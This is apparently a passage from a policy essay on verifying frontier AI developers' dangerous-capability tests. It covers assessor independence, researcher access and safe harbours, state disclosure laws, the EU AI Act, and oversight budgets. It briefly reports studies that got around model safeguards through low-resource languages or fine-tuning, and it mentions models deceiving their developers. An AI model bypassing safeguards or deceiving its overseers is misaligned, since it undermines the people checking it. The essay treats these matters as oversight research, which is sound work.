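Epoch has since become much more open. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists its larger donors and clients, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and discloses that Epoch invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. In 2026 OpenAI hired Epoch for a "FrontierMath Data Audit". Readers can now take these ties into account but can't tell how much any of them matters.

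### Other ways to pay and choose

Each of the usual remedies deals with a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | How it works | Precedent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Developers pay into a fund, which pays the assessor | The Gujarat trial | Someone must run the fund and set fees |
| Assignment by a regulator | The developer can't reward leniency with the next contract | The Gujarat trial | The assessor may lack the right skills or have to learn the company from scratch |
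| Rotation | The assessor has fewer years of income to protect | The three-year limit in Gujarat's old system | Each new assessor repeats the learning |
| Cooling-off period | A job offer from the developer is worth less | California's new rules for AI auditors | Fewer experts can or want to do the work |
| Disclosure | Readers can discount a verdict from an assessor with close ties | Epoch AI's list of funders | The ties remain |
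| Payment by insurers | The payer loses money if the assessor misses a danger | Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers backed in the 1890s to test electrical equipment | Insurers care only about losses they would have to cover |

Rotating assessors seems to be a weak safeguard on its own. Gujarat limited auditors to three years at a plant, and they still falsely passed 29% of readings, perhaps because a lenient auditor could always find work at other plants. Rotation would work better if an outside body chose the next assessor. If Quill's contract for three models also ruled out renewal, Quill would have no further work to protect when the contract ended.

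A fund needn't be expensive for developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that even a small levy could pay for many more audits. At 0.2% of revenue, a company earning $500 million a year would contribute $1 million, the lower end of their estimate for an AAL-2 audit. But a fund does little for independence if the company still chooses the assessor, as Quill's numbers show. Legislators who have to pick one reform should start with who chooses the assessor, not who pays. The Illinois and California laws prohibit fees that depend on the verdict, but they let the developer choose the assessor.

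Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who leave a developer to become assessors and for assessors who leave to join a developer. The second kind matters more for the verdict, because it makes a job at Tarn less attractive as a reward. It also requires people to give up some of the best salaries in the industry for a year, and assessment organizations may have to pay them more to accept that.

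Brundage and colleagues see promise in insurers because an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk. Kahn writes that insurers could require an audit before covering either a developer or a business that depends on the developer's models. This could work well for ordinary losses, such as those from a faulty model that halts a client's operations. It suits capability tests less well, because the harm from an engineered pathogen could far exceed any policy's limit. An insurer that would pay no more than that limit has little reason to fund an expensive search for the worst case. It could also protect itself more cheaply by excluding such harms from the policy.

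For capability testing, the strongest combination is probably to choose assessors by lottery from those with the right speciality, appoint them for a fixed term, and re-check everything countable without notice. Someone would have to run that lottery and decide who is qualified to enter it. A government office would face the political pressure that CAISI has faced. If the assessors ran it themselves, they would be deciding which of their friends could get the work.

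## Access for independent researchers

Researchers at universities and elsewhere who study models on their own initiative don't need a contract with Tarn or a place in a lottery. They choose their own questions, and most wouldn't lose a client if they concluded that Tarn's hacking test was worthless. But most can use only the product Tarn sells to everyone, under terms that may forbid the experiments they want to run.

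### From application to publication

The main proposal for expanding researchers' access is structured access, in which they use a model through an interface the developer controls while the weights stay on the developer's servers. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) mentions early programmes for universities, governments and civil society, including one for OPT-175B, a 2022 language model.

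Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers in 12 sessions to find out what a structured access programme should offer. Some researchers had dropped projects because they couldn't get suitable access to a model. In seven of the interviews, researchers raised this problem about abilities that appear only in the largest models, which outsiders can examine least. Measuring what a model can do needed less access than most other research. Much of it could be done by running many prompts automatically, preferably with fine-tuning as well.

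Bucknall and Trager recommend a "research API", an interface like the one for paying customers but with extra features for researchers. Suppose a university computer scientist, Ines, wants to use one to repeat Tarn's hacking test.

She applies by describing her experiment and the access it requires. A board independent of Tarn's own research weighs the benefits against the risks and grants the minimum access she needs. More sensitive kinds of access go only to people who have earned more trust, perhaps by signing a confidentiality agreement. Bucknall and Trager acknowledge that somebody would have to decide what counts as research and who qualifies for each level of access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting universities, nonprofits or public bodies choose the researchers. As a precedent, it cites the University of Michigan,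 which acted as the intermediary for research on Meta's social media data.

Once Ines has access, she can see exactly which version of the model she is using and can keep using it after Tarn releases the next one. She can also see the probabilities behind its outputs, fine-tune the model and compare it with related models of different sizes. Bucknall and Trager left out access to the model's internals because they considered it too sensitive to grant for methods that were still immature in 2023.

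Under the scheme Longpre and colleagues propose, Tarn could trace her queries to her university's access key, and the university would be responsible for any misuse. That gives the university a good reason to choose its researchers carefully, but it might also make a cautious university refuse the hacking and biology projects that matter most here.

The rules on publication need the most care. Bucknall and Trager propose sharing sensitive facts about a model, such as what is in its training data, only with researchers who promise to keep them confidential, and they note that this could limit what those researchers publish. If Ines found Tarn's test tasks in the training data and couldn't say so, her work would be useless to anyone relying on the test. A programme suited to checking tests would include an advance agreement on which details stay secret and guarantee that she could publish her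 conclusion.

### What a replication can find

Ines could repeat the published test, but this is expensive. 50 attempts at 100 million tokens each would use 5 billion tokens, which cost $10,000 at an assumed price of $2 per million. She could also look for mistakes in the tasks and the scoring, or check whether Tarn's conclusion holds on networks that Tarn didn't build. If the model fails on Tarn's network but breaks into two of her five networks, Tarn's reported results are still accurate, but its conclusion that the model can't attack a company is wrong.

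Outsiders have already found serious mistakes in a well-known benchmark. In July 2025 the nonprofit research lab FutureHouse checked the official answers to chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against the scientific literature and estimated that about 29% conflicted with published evidence. The exam's makers then arranged their own expert review of questions on biology, chemistry and health, and estimated the rate of disagreement at about 18%.

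Errors on this scale could decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a developer set a threshold of 80% on such a test. If 29% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 71% and miss the threshold. If 18% are wrong, the same model will score 82% and cross it.

FutureHouse could check the questions because the exam's makers had published them, but developers keep many of their tests of dangerous abilities private. For a private biology test, a developer could let a few vetted biologists check the questions in confidence and then publish only the error rate. This would be cheap and require no access to the model.

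Research on released models has also shown that developers' safety measures don't always work outside the conditions the developers tested. Longpre and colleagues list studies in which researchers got around safeguards by prompting in languages with little training data, or removed them using the developer's own paid fine-tuning service. These studies tested safeguards, not capabilities, but the same approach would work for capability tests if researchers had a model that didn't refuse.

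Replication also requires the same model. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) notes that older models often become unavailable after newer ones come out. If Ines tests a later version of Tarn 4 and gets a different score, Tarn can attribute the difference to changes in the model, and she can't show otherwise.

### Bans, lawsuits and safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues examined the terms of service of leading AI companies in early 2024 and found that the terms banned much of the research that finds flaws in models, including attempts to get past safeguards. A company could close a researcher's account without giving a reason. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its system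 copied existing works. He lost his subscription each time, which soon added up to hundreds of dollars.

Independent researchers also faced legal risk. US law lets companies sue people who exceed their authorised access to a computer or get round technical protections on copyrighted work. OpenAI argued in court that The New York Times's research into its model amounted to hacking. Some companies protected security researchers, but mostly when they studied traditional problems such as break-ins to user accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

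It is hard to know how much research these rules prevented. Longpre et al. relied on informal discussions with colleagues, and they note that this leaves out anyone the rules had scared off entirely. They also say that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. The effect on researchers' choice of topic may be more worrying. Some researchers said they were tempted to study milder problems that were less likely to get them banned, which would reduce research on dangerous abilities the most.

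They propose that companies make two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its published rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise those researchers' accounts, to have applications reviewed independently, and to let researchers appeal suspensions. In return, researchers report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and stop if they come across other people's data.

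One objection is that criminals will claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues answer that the legal protection depends on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards, so someone who misuses a model gains nothing by claiming to be a researcher. This works well for most flaws but less well for decisions about suspending accounts, because a company that sees someone asking for help with a pathogen can't wait for a court. Some vetting in advance seems unavoidable for such topics. The companies' promises also can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

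After an early draft from Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI responded by extending its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the researchers thought the scope was still ambiguous. In 2025 a follow-up paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, called for standard reports of AI flaws and a way to send them to every company whose models might share the flaw.

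Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice commit, with some exceptions, to give an "adequate" number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules when testing and publishing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, and Meta refused. Each company sets its own admission criteria and decides how many evaluators are adequate, so it could formally comply while excluding its harshest critics.

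The access matters more to Ines than the protection from lawsuits. A safe harbour alone would let her test the public version of Tarn 4 without fear, but she would mostly be measuring its refusals.

### A legal right to data

Researchers who study social media also struggled to get access to data, and in Europe they won a legal right to it. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks" such as illegal content or harm to elections. Researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public. For internal data, a national regulator must first vet the researchers and then orders the platform to provide it.

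Results for public data vary by company. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search* (Bruns, 2026) reports from a conference keynote that platforms interpret their obligations very differently. Elsewhere Bruns notes that X has rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three quarters. According to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026), X received the first fine under the DSA, and in July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to improve researchers' access and gave the company six months to carry it out.

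The route to internal data opened in October 2025 and has been much slower. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next* reports that in a survey by the Irish regulator, which oversees most of the big platforms, 103 researchers planned to apply within a year and expected to make 602 requests. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. According to the keynote that Bruns attended in mid-September, no applications had been approved.

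That zero may be wrong. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch made one of the first requests, for data on whether Google's AI-written summaries stop people from visiting the source websites. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes AlgorithmWatch as already using its access. Either way, very few researchers can have received any internal data in the first year.

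Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe applying for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. On 19 February 2026 the Irish regulator turned them down on five of seven points. They hadn't proved that they were independent of commercial interests, that their data security was good enough, or that they qualified as researchers, although they worked full-time at two universities. Their documents on that last point were in a language the Irish regulator doesn't use.

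The researchers blame themselves for treating a legal procedure like a grant application. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. They also warn that researchers may be unable to share the data outside their team, which makes it hard for others to check the findings. A law that gave researchers access to a developer's test logs could therefore still leave the public relying on one team's account of them.

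Since 31 August 2026 the DSA has also covered an AI developer, OpenAI. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine after OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly users of its search function in the EU (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). From January 2027, vetted researchers can request internal data from OpenAI.

Researchers probably couldn't use the DSA's right to data to check OpenAI's capability tests. ChatGPT's designation is based on its search function, and Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is still unclear how far the duties extend to the rest of ChatGPT. Public security is among the risks that researchers may study, so a researcher could try requesting the records of a hacking test. But nothing in the DSA clearly entitles researchers to run new experiments on a helpful-only model. The right to data also applies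 only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it would not cover a model that a developer keeps from the general public because it is dangerous, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

Researchers also have to request data they have never seen. The DSA requires platforms to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but the catalogues are still superficial, according to the keynote. A similar law for AI should require developers to publish a list of every capability test they started, with the dates and number of attempts, so that researchers know what to ask for.

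### What nobody can require of a researcher

Ines can discredit a test with one good finding, and Tarn can't stop her by withholding a fee. But a certifier has to examine the tests of every model it covers, while researchers choose the models that are easiest to access and attract the most interest. In 2024, according to Longpre and colleagues, most independent testing focused on Meta's models, which people could download, and OpenAI's, which were powerful and popular. A smaller developer's tests may have escaped criticism only because nobody has examined them.

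Timing is also a problem. Goanta and Iamnitchi waited 16 weeks before being refused, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after announcing that the model had reached the Critical level. Approving trusted researchers in advance would shorten the wait, but no one could require them to set aside their teaching and finish their work before a release.

Academic careers also create poor incentives for certification. A paper showing that a famous company's test is broken will attract attention, whereas a careful replication that agrees with the company may be hard to publish. A certifier needs both kinds of result, but academics would rarely confirm that a test is sound. Funders could pay for replications whatever the outcome, but those researchers would then be doing something close to contract work.

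Even a paper that finds serious flaws in a developer's testing has no formal effect, because independent researchers can't issue or withdraw certificates. The certifier could give their work more influence by inviting them to challenge certificates, answering each serious challenge publicly by a fixed date, and suspending the certificate if the developer refuses to release the records needed to settle it.

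## Duties to disclose, and regulators who can demand evidence

A law can put pressure on a developer's testing without creating a certifier, by requiring the developer to publish what it found, punishing false claims, and letting officials demand the records. Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law* describes California's law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into commitments others can monitor and enforce. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours mandatory transparency as a starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

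### How a published claim disciplines a test

Suppose a law makes Tarn publish its claim that Tarn 4 failed all 50 attempts on the hardened network. Ines can try to disprove it on the released model. A rival can point out that its own test used ten times the budget. An engineer who knows about the two unpublished batches can go to a prosecutor. Tarn will anticipate these challenges and may test more carefully. It may also make a vaguer claim, such as "the model showed no meaningful ability to attack hardened networks", which would be very hard to prove false. A disclosure law therefore has to specify how much detail it requires, or companies will protect themselves by saying little.

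Publication also needs readers who know what to look for. Few people could tell that 10 million tokens is too small a budget for a 32-step attack. Many people with that expertise work for rival developers, for government institutes that rely on Tarn's cooperation, or for assessors who hope Tarn will hire them.

The enforcer's job is harder because she has to show that the claim was wrong, which usually takes records that only Tarn holds. California allows the same good-faith defence as Illinois, which could help Tarn if its engineers sincerely thought 10 million tokens was enough. Enforcers can use such laws more easily against a developer that lies about a test than against one that runs a bad test.

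The fine also has to be large enough to deter a developer. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. If an honest report would delay a release and cost Tarn $2 million, one such fine wouldn't deter it from filing a dishonest report, even if exposure were certain. Bad publicity might, but only if somebody exposes the dishonesty.

### Three state laws on one template

California's *SB 53* (2025) has been in effect since January 2026. New York has since rewritten its RAISE Act to resemble it, and Illinois followed with SB 315. The three laws share the same core requirements, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The rules on testing apply to the same large developers as the Illinois audit requirement.

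| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| What the developer publishes about its tests | Summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Substantially the same | The same, in machine-readable form |
| What it publishes about outside evaluators | How it uses them in general, and how far they were involved with this model | Substantially the same | The same |
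| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Voters elect the attorney general in all three states, so the enforcers don't depend on developers for fees or invitations. Politics can still influence them. An attorney general might sue a famous company to win votes, or go easy on a large local employer.

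California only requires Tarn to summarise the assessments it carried out under its own safety framework. If the framework doesn't mention hardened networks, Tarn can run that test and leave an unfavourable result out of the summary. It still can't mislead readers about the risk, but it has no separate duty to report the test.

The clause on outside evaluators requires even less. Tarn has to disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", so it could probably comply with a sentence saying that a security firm tested the model before release. Tarn doesn't have to name Quill, describe Quill's access or publish Quill's report.

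### What Tarn could leave out

None of the three laws requires a developer to publish its test code, tasks, transcripts, token budget or number of attempts. California encourages disclosures that match industry best practice but doesn't require them. Tarn could probably comply by publishing two sentences: "We assessed the model's ability to attack a simulated corporate network without human help. It did not complete the attack." A reader couldn't tell from this that the token budget made success impossible.

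The text from the Illinois General Assembly calls for the summaries to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would make comparisons easier if every developer filled in the same fields, but the law doesn't list any, so a summary could be machine-readable and still vague.

The rules on redaction are stricter than those on content. Tarn must justify anything it redacts, as with the Illinois audit report, and keep the full text for five years. But leaving a detail out of the document in the first place isn't redaction, so Tarn can omit the token budget from its summary without explaining why. The five-year rule also doesn't clearly require Tarn to keep the test logs.

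California officials learn a little more than the public. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. SB 53 gives the office no specific power to inspect the tests behind these summaries. The attorney general would have to use general investigative powers or a lawsuit to get the test records.

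Employees may be the best source of evidence. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The engineer who knows about Tarn's missing batches would probably qualify. An engineer who only thinks the test was poor has weaker protection, since she needs reasonable cause to believe that Tarn broke the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. The provision covers the developer's employees, so it doesn't protect Quill's staff. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

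Incident reports could expose a bad test, but the definition of a reportable incident is too narrow to cover most cases. Developers must report catastrophic harm, certain losses of control or thefts of weights that injure or kill someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. If a criminal used Tarn 4 to break into a mid-sized company and copy its customer database, the model would have done what Tarn said it couldn't do. But if nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, Tarn would probably have nothing to report.

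*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the basic design of SB 53, which it describes as trusting companies to choose and disclose their risk practices while government bodies check their claims. The aim is to gather evidence before legislators write stricter rules. That order is sensible, but for capability tests the law relies much more on trust than on verification. The report itself calls for California to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models.

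California may soon move from disclosure towards certification. On 18 November 2026, the Governor's announcement *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended that the state write baseline standards itself and that companies undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. If the legislature agrees, this shift would begin less than a year after California's disclosure law took effect.

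### Models below the compute line

All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less, including some that advanced the frontier. If that is accurate, most of a leading developer's 2026 releases don't meet the laws' definition of a frontier model.

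California and Illinois count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success on tasks) or other material modification. New York probably does too, since its definitions are very similar. If Anthropic's figure had covered only the first stage of training, the full total might have put many of its models over the laws' threshold. But *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. This is second-hand, but if it's right, the counting rule doesn't bring those models under the laws.

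The rule can still produce odd results. Suppose Tarn 4 took 7 × 10²⁵ operations for its first training run and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10²⁵, so it isn't a frontier model. If Tarn spends another 2 × 10²⁵ on an update in the spring, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶, and Tarn must publish a report on the update though it owed none on the original. If Tarn trains a new, smaller model on Tarn 4's answers, the wording doesn't clearly require Tarn to count any of the computing that went into Tarn 4.

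Anthropic as a company is still covered, because a developer that has trained one model above the line stays a frontier developer, and Kaplan says "most" models, not all. One commenter on backslashN's post guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models are above the line, in which case the laws would still cover the company's most capable systems. But the duty to publish test summaries applies to each model separately. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also refers to frontier models, so a false claim about hacking tests on a smaller model might fall outside the ban. The attorney general could still act if the company had misrepresented how it followed its own framework. A developer whose models are all below the line has no duties under SB 53.

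Outsiders can't easily tell which models are covered. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the computing power used to build Claude models have typically been too high, so anyone relying on them would have thought the laws covered more models than they do.

Better training methods will make this worse. If a new method cuts the computing needed by a factor of three, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 7 × 10²⁵ next year. None of the three laws would then cover it, even though it would be no less dangerous.

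California can't quickly change which developers SB 53 covers, because any change needs a new law. A California State Assembly analysis records that an earlier version of the bill let the attorney general make such changes by regulation. The final version instead requires the state's technology department to send the legislature recommendations every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider under the statute, including whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

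David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations would burden smaller developers and help richer ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). The article puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed cutoff, but Kaplan's statement suggests that the gap is much smaller for many of them. A revenue test like the states' would also protect most small companies.

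The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would regulate relatively harmless models. Legislators could avoid that by defining frontier models by their abilities instead of computing power, but then a developer's own capability tests would determine whether the law applied, and Tarn could escape the rules on testing by testing badly. Legislators could also use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have now published theirs. However, pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so it would miss abilities that a model gains later.

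### The European route, step by step

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower than the American laws do. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate smaller models based on their capabilities. The Act counts all computing meant to improve a model before release, including computing used to generate synthetic training data. It would cover Tarn 4, at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, but the American laws would not.

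Tarn's first duty under Article 55 of the Act is to evaluate the model with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The American laws mostly require Tarn to keep its own promises, whereas in Europe a test with far too small a budget could itself be a breach, even if Tarn described it honestly.

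Tarn can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice, whose technical requirements for tests are far more detailed than anything in the state laws. It must then send the Commission's AI Office a confidential model report by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if Tarn provides an interim version and the Office accepts that it is acting in good faith. Tarn may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The report covers the tests, their results, and the testers' access and resources, which should include the token budget.

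The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Even this few could expose a common fault. Suppose that 20 of Tarn's 50 attempts ran out of tokens while the model was still working. Five attempts picked at random would include at least one of these 93% of the time. If a fault in the simulated network had crashed only 5 of the 50, the samples would include a crashed attempt 42% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but Tarn draws them, and samples from the published batch can't reveal that two other batches exist.

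The Code also requires Tarn to let qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless Tarn shows that the model is no riskier than one already assessed or cannot find a suitable evaluator. Tarn's evidence for the first exception can include its own scores on quick benchmarks, so weak elicitation could exempt the model from the outside test that might have revealed that weakness. To use the second, Tarn must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must justify either exception in the model report.

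These evaluators make their own assessment of the model and don't have to review Tarn's tests. The AI Office is responsible for that review. It receives both sets of results and could ask about any differences.

The public sees much less of this, because signatories publish a summary of the model report only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. European officials therefore get more detail than the American laws give the public. An independent expert like Ines can't count on seeing the token budget under either system.

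### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers in the order the AI Office would probably use them.

It would start by requesting documents and information. In Tarn's case, the most useful request would be for a list of every attempt it started on the hardened network, including those that crashed or went unpublished. Tarn could be fined for an incomplete or misleading answer, so hiding the two batches would be much riskier than leaving them out of a public summary.

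If the documents aren't enough, or if the Commission's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model directly. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The experts could rerun Tarn's test with a larger budget. This is close to what a certifier would do, except that Tarn can't choose the experts or set the terms of their work.

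The Commission can then order Tarn to comply with its obligations or reduce a risk, and in extreme cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If poor testing saved Tarn €2 million, a €15 million fine would deter it once the chance of being caught passed about 13%.

Before it evaluates a model or orders changes, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and it says it prefers compliance dialogues to formal proceedings. If Tarn offers to fix a problem during the dialogue, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter. Dialogue could work well for capability tests, because a developer can rerun a test within days, while a legal case could last longer than the model stays on sale. But requests and dialogues don't have to be public, so outsiders can't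 easily tell whether the Office is getting bad tests corrected or doing nothing, or how much it has used its powers so far.

The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act gives some idea of how quickly it is likely to act. Christoph notes that it opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission has also said it will trust signatories of the Code more and send other companies more requests for information. This rewards companies for signing, but officials can learn very little from a signature about whether a company chose a sensible token budget for its tests.

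The Commission has better access than any voluntary assessor and is more independent of developers, because it needs no invitation and no developer can drop it after a critical finding. However, it never has to judge whether a developer's tests were good, which makes it weaker as a certifier. It may examine one developer's tests closely and another's hardly at all, and a lack of action doesn't show that the tests were good. Its scrutiny, like the Illinois audit, will also come mostly after release.

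### What developers have published so far

Developers' reporting was uneven before any of these laws applied. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it found that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. The clearest example is xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model report. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, in what it called an experimental release, and published the model card about three weeks later.

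SB 53 would now require a large developer to publish its summaries at or before release. But the law doesn't treat sharing a model with outsiders as a release if the main purpose is for them to help develop or evaluate it. A company might argue that this exception covers an "experimental" release. That argument would be weak if millions of people were using the model for ordinary work, but stronger for a preview given to a few hundred testers.

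In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an early complaint under SB 53. It accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without protections that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the protections to apply only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. The accusation doesn't prove a violation, but the dispute shows how publishing a framework can let a small outside group compare a company's promises with its releases and force the company to explain itself. It also shows that ambiguous wording can make such an accusation easier to contest.

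Some reports contain far more than any law requires. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI warned that one of the scores might be inflated. But even detailed reports can rest on evidence that readers never see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR found no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted it to comment on, yet the Risk Report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, while ordinary readers had only the report. A rule about redactions, like the one in SB 53, would not help those readers, because Anthropic hadn't redacted anything.

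METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which is more than the state laws would guarantee for a test summary. Readers still have to rely on METR's account of the redacted evidence, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

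### Reasons for withholding detail

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is believable for a study of how the company does its research. It can also apply to prompts and scaffolds, which a rival could copy to get more out of its own models. It is a much weaker reason to withhold Tarn's token budget. A competitor would learn almost nothing useful from knowing that Tarn allowed 10 million tokens per attempt, and AISI publishes its own budgets.

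Developers can also be more open than this argument suggests. Kaplan notes that AI companies rarely share their pretraining loss, but he published Anthropic's a month after OpenAI's chief scientist did the same for OpenAI. Each company may mainly have been reluctant to go first. A law requiring every large developer to disclose the same facts would remove that worry.

Safety and the risk that published tasks will leak into training data are better reasons for withholding information. They support keeping the tasks and transcripts confidential, with an independent body checking them as STREAM proposes, but they don't justify hiding how many attempts Tarn made, which version it tested or whether the score was still rising when testing stopped.

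Liability gives companies a further reason to be vague. "Zero successes in 50 attempts" is much easier to prove false than "no meaningful ability", so a company's lawyers will prefer the second. Legislators could reduce this incentive by protecting companies that promptly correct honest mistakes, as OpenAI did with its health figures for Astra. They could also require companies to publish a short form giving the model version, every attempt started, the token budget and the access outsiders had. The form would reveal few secrets and would give the attorney general a specific statement to test in court.

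## Whether there are enough people, money and time

A form that lists every attempt Tarn made is useful only if somebody has time to check it. Most of the candidates are short of staff, and the work has to fit into the weeks before a release.

### What the candidates have

The UK's AI Security Institute is the best funded of the public testers. It puts its funding at £66 million a year, about $88 million, and its technical staff at more than 100. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026), HM Treasury promised the institute another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, without saying over how many years.

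CAISI gets $10 million a year from Congress. The advocacy group ARI (2026) noted in a letter to Congress that this is less than a fifth of the $55 million that NIST receives for its work on AI. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer puts it at about a sixth because it includes a loan from a government technology fund, which brought CAISI's total for 2026 to about $15 million. Transformer also says that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. Its article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that AISI employed about 250 people in August 2025, 90 of them technical. If the comparison covers all staff, CAISI has fewer than about 80 people.

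| Body | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million a year (mid-2026), plus the £120 million promised in October | More than 100 technical staff (mid-2026) |
| US CAISI | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan (2026) | Probably fewer than 80 in all (July 2026) |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million (2025) | More than 140, of whom just over 40 work in the AI safety unit (June 2026) |

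The EU staff numbers come from the Commission's reply to a member of the European Parliament, summarised in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for July. At the end of that month, Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, which could nearly double the number doing that work. But in early October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) still cited about 40 people for the safety unit.

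Private assessors may soon have more money than any of these bodies. METR received about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026, though its donors may expect that to last for years. Accenture and Anthropic plan a five-year investment that would average at least $400 million a year, more than four times AISI's budget. Developers rarely disclose what they spend on their own capability tests, but Anthropic's half of that investment, about $200 million a year, shows what one developer can afford to spend on having others test its models.

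### The $84 million estimate

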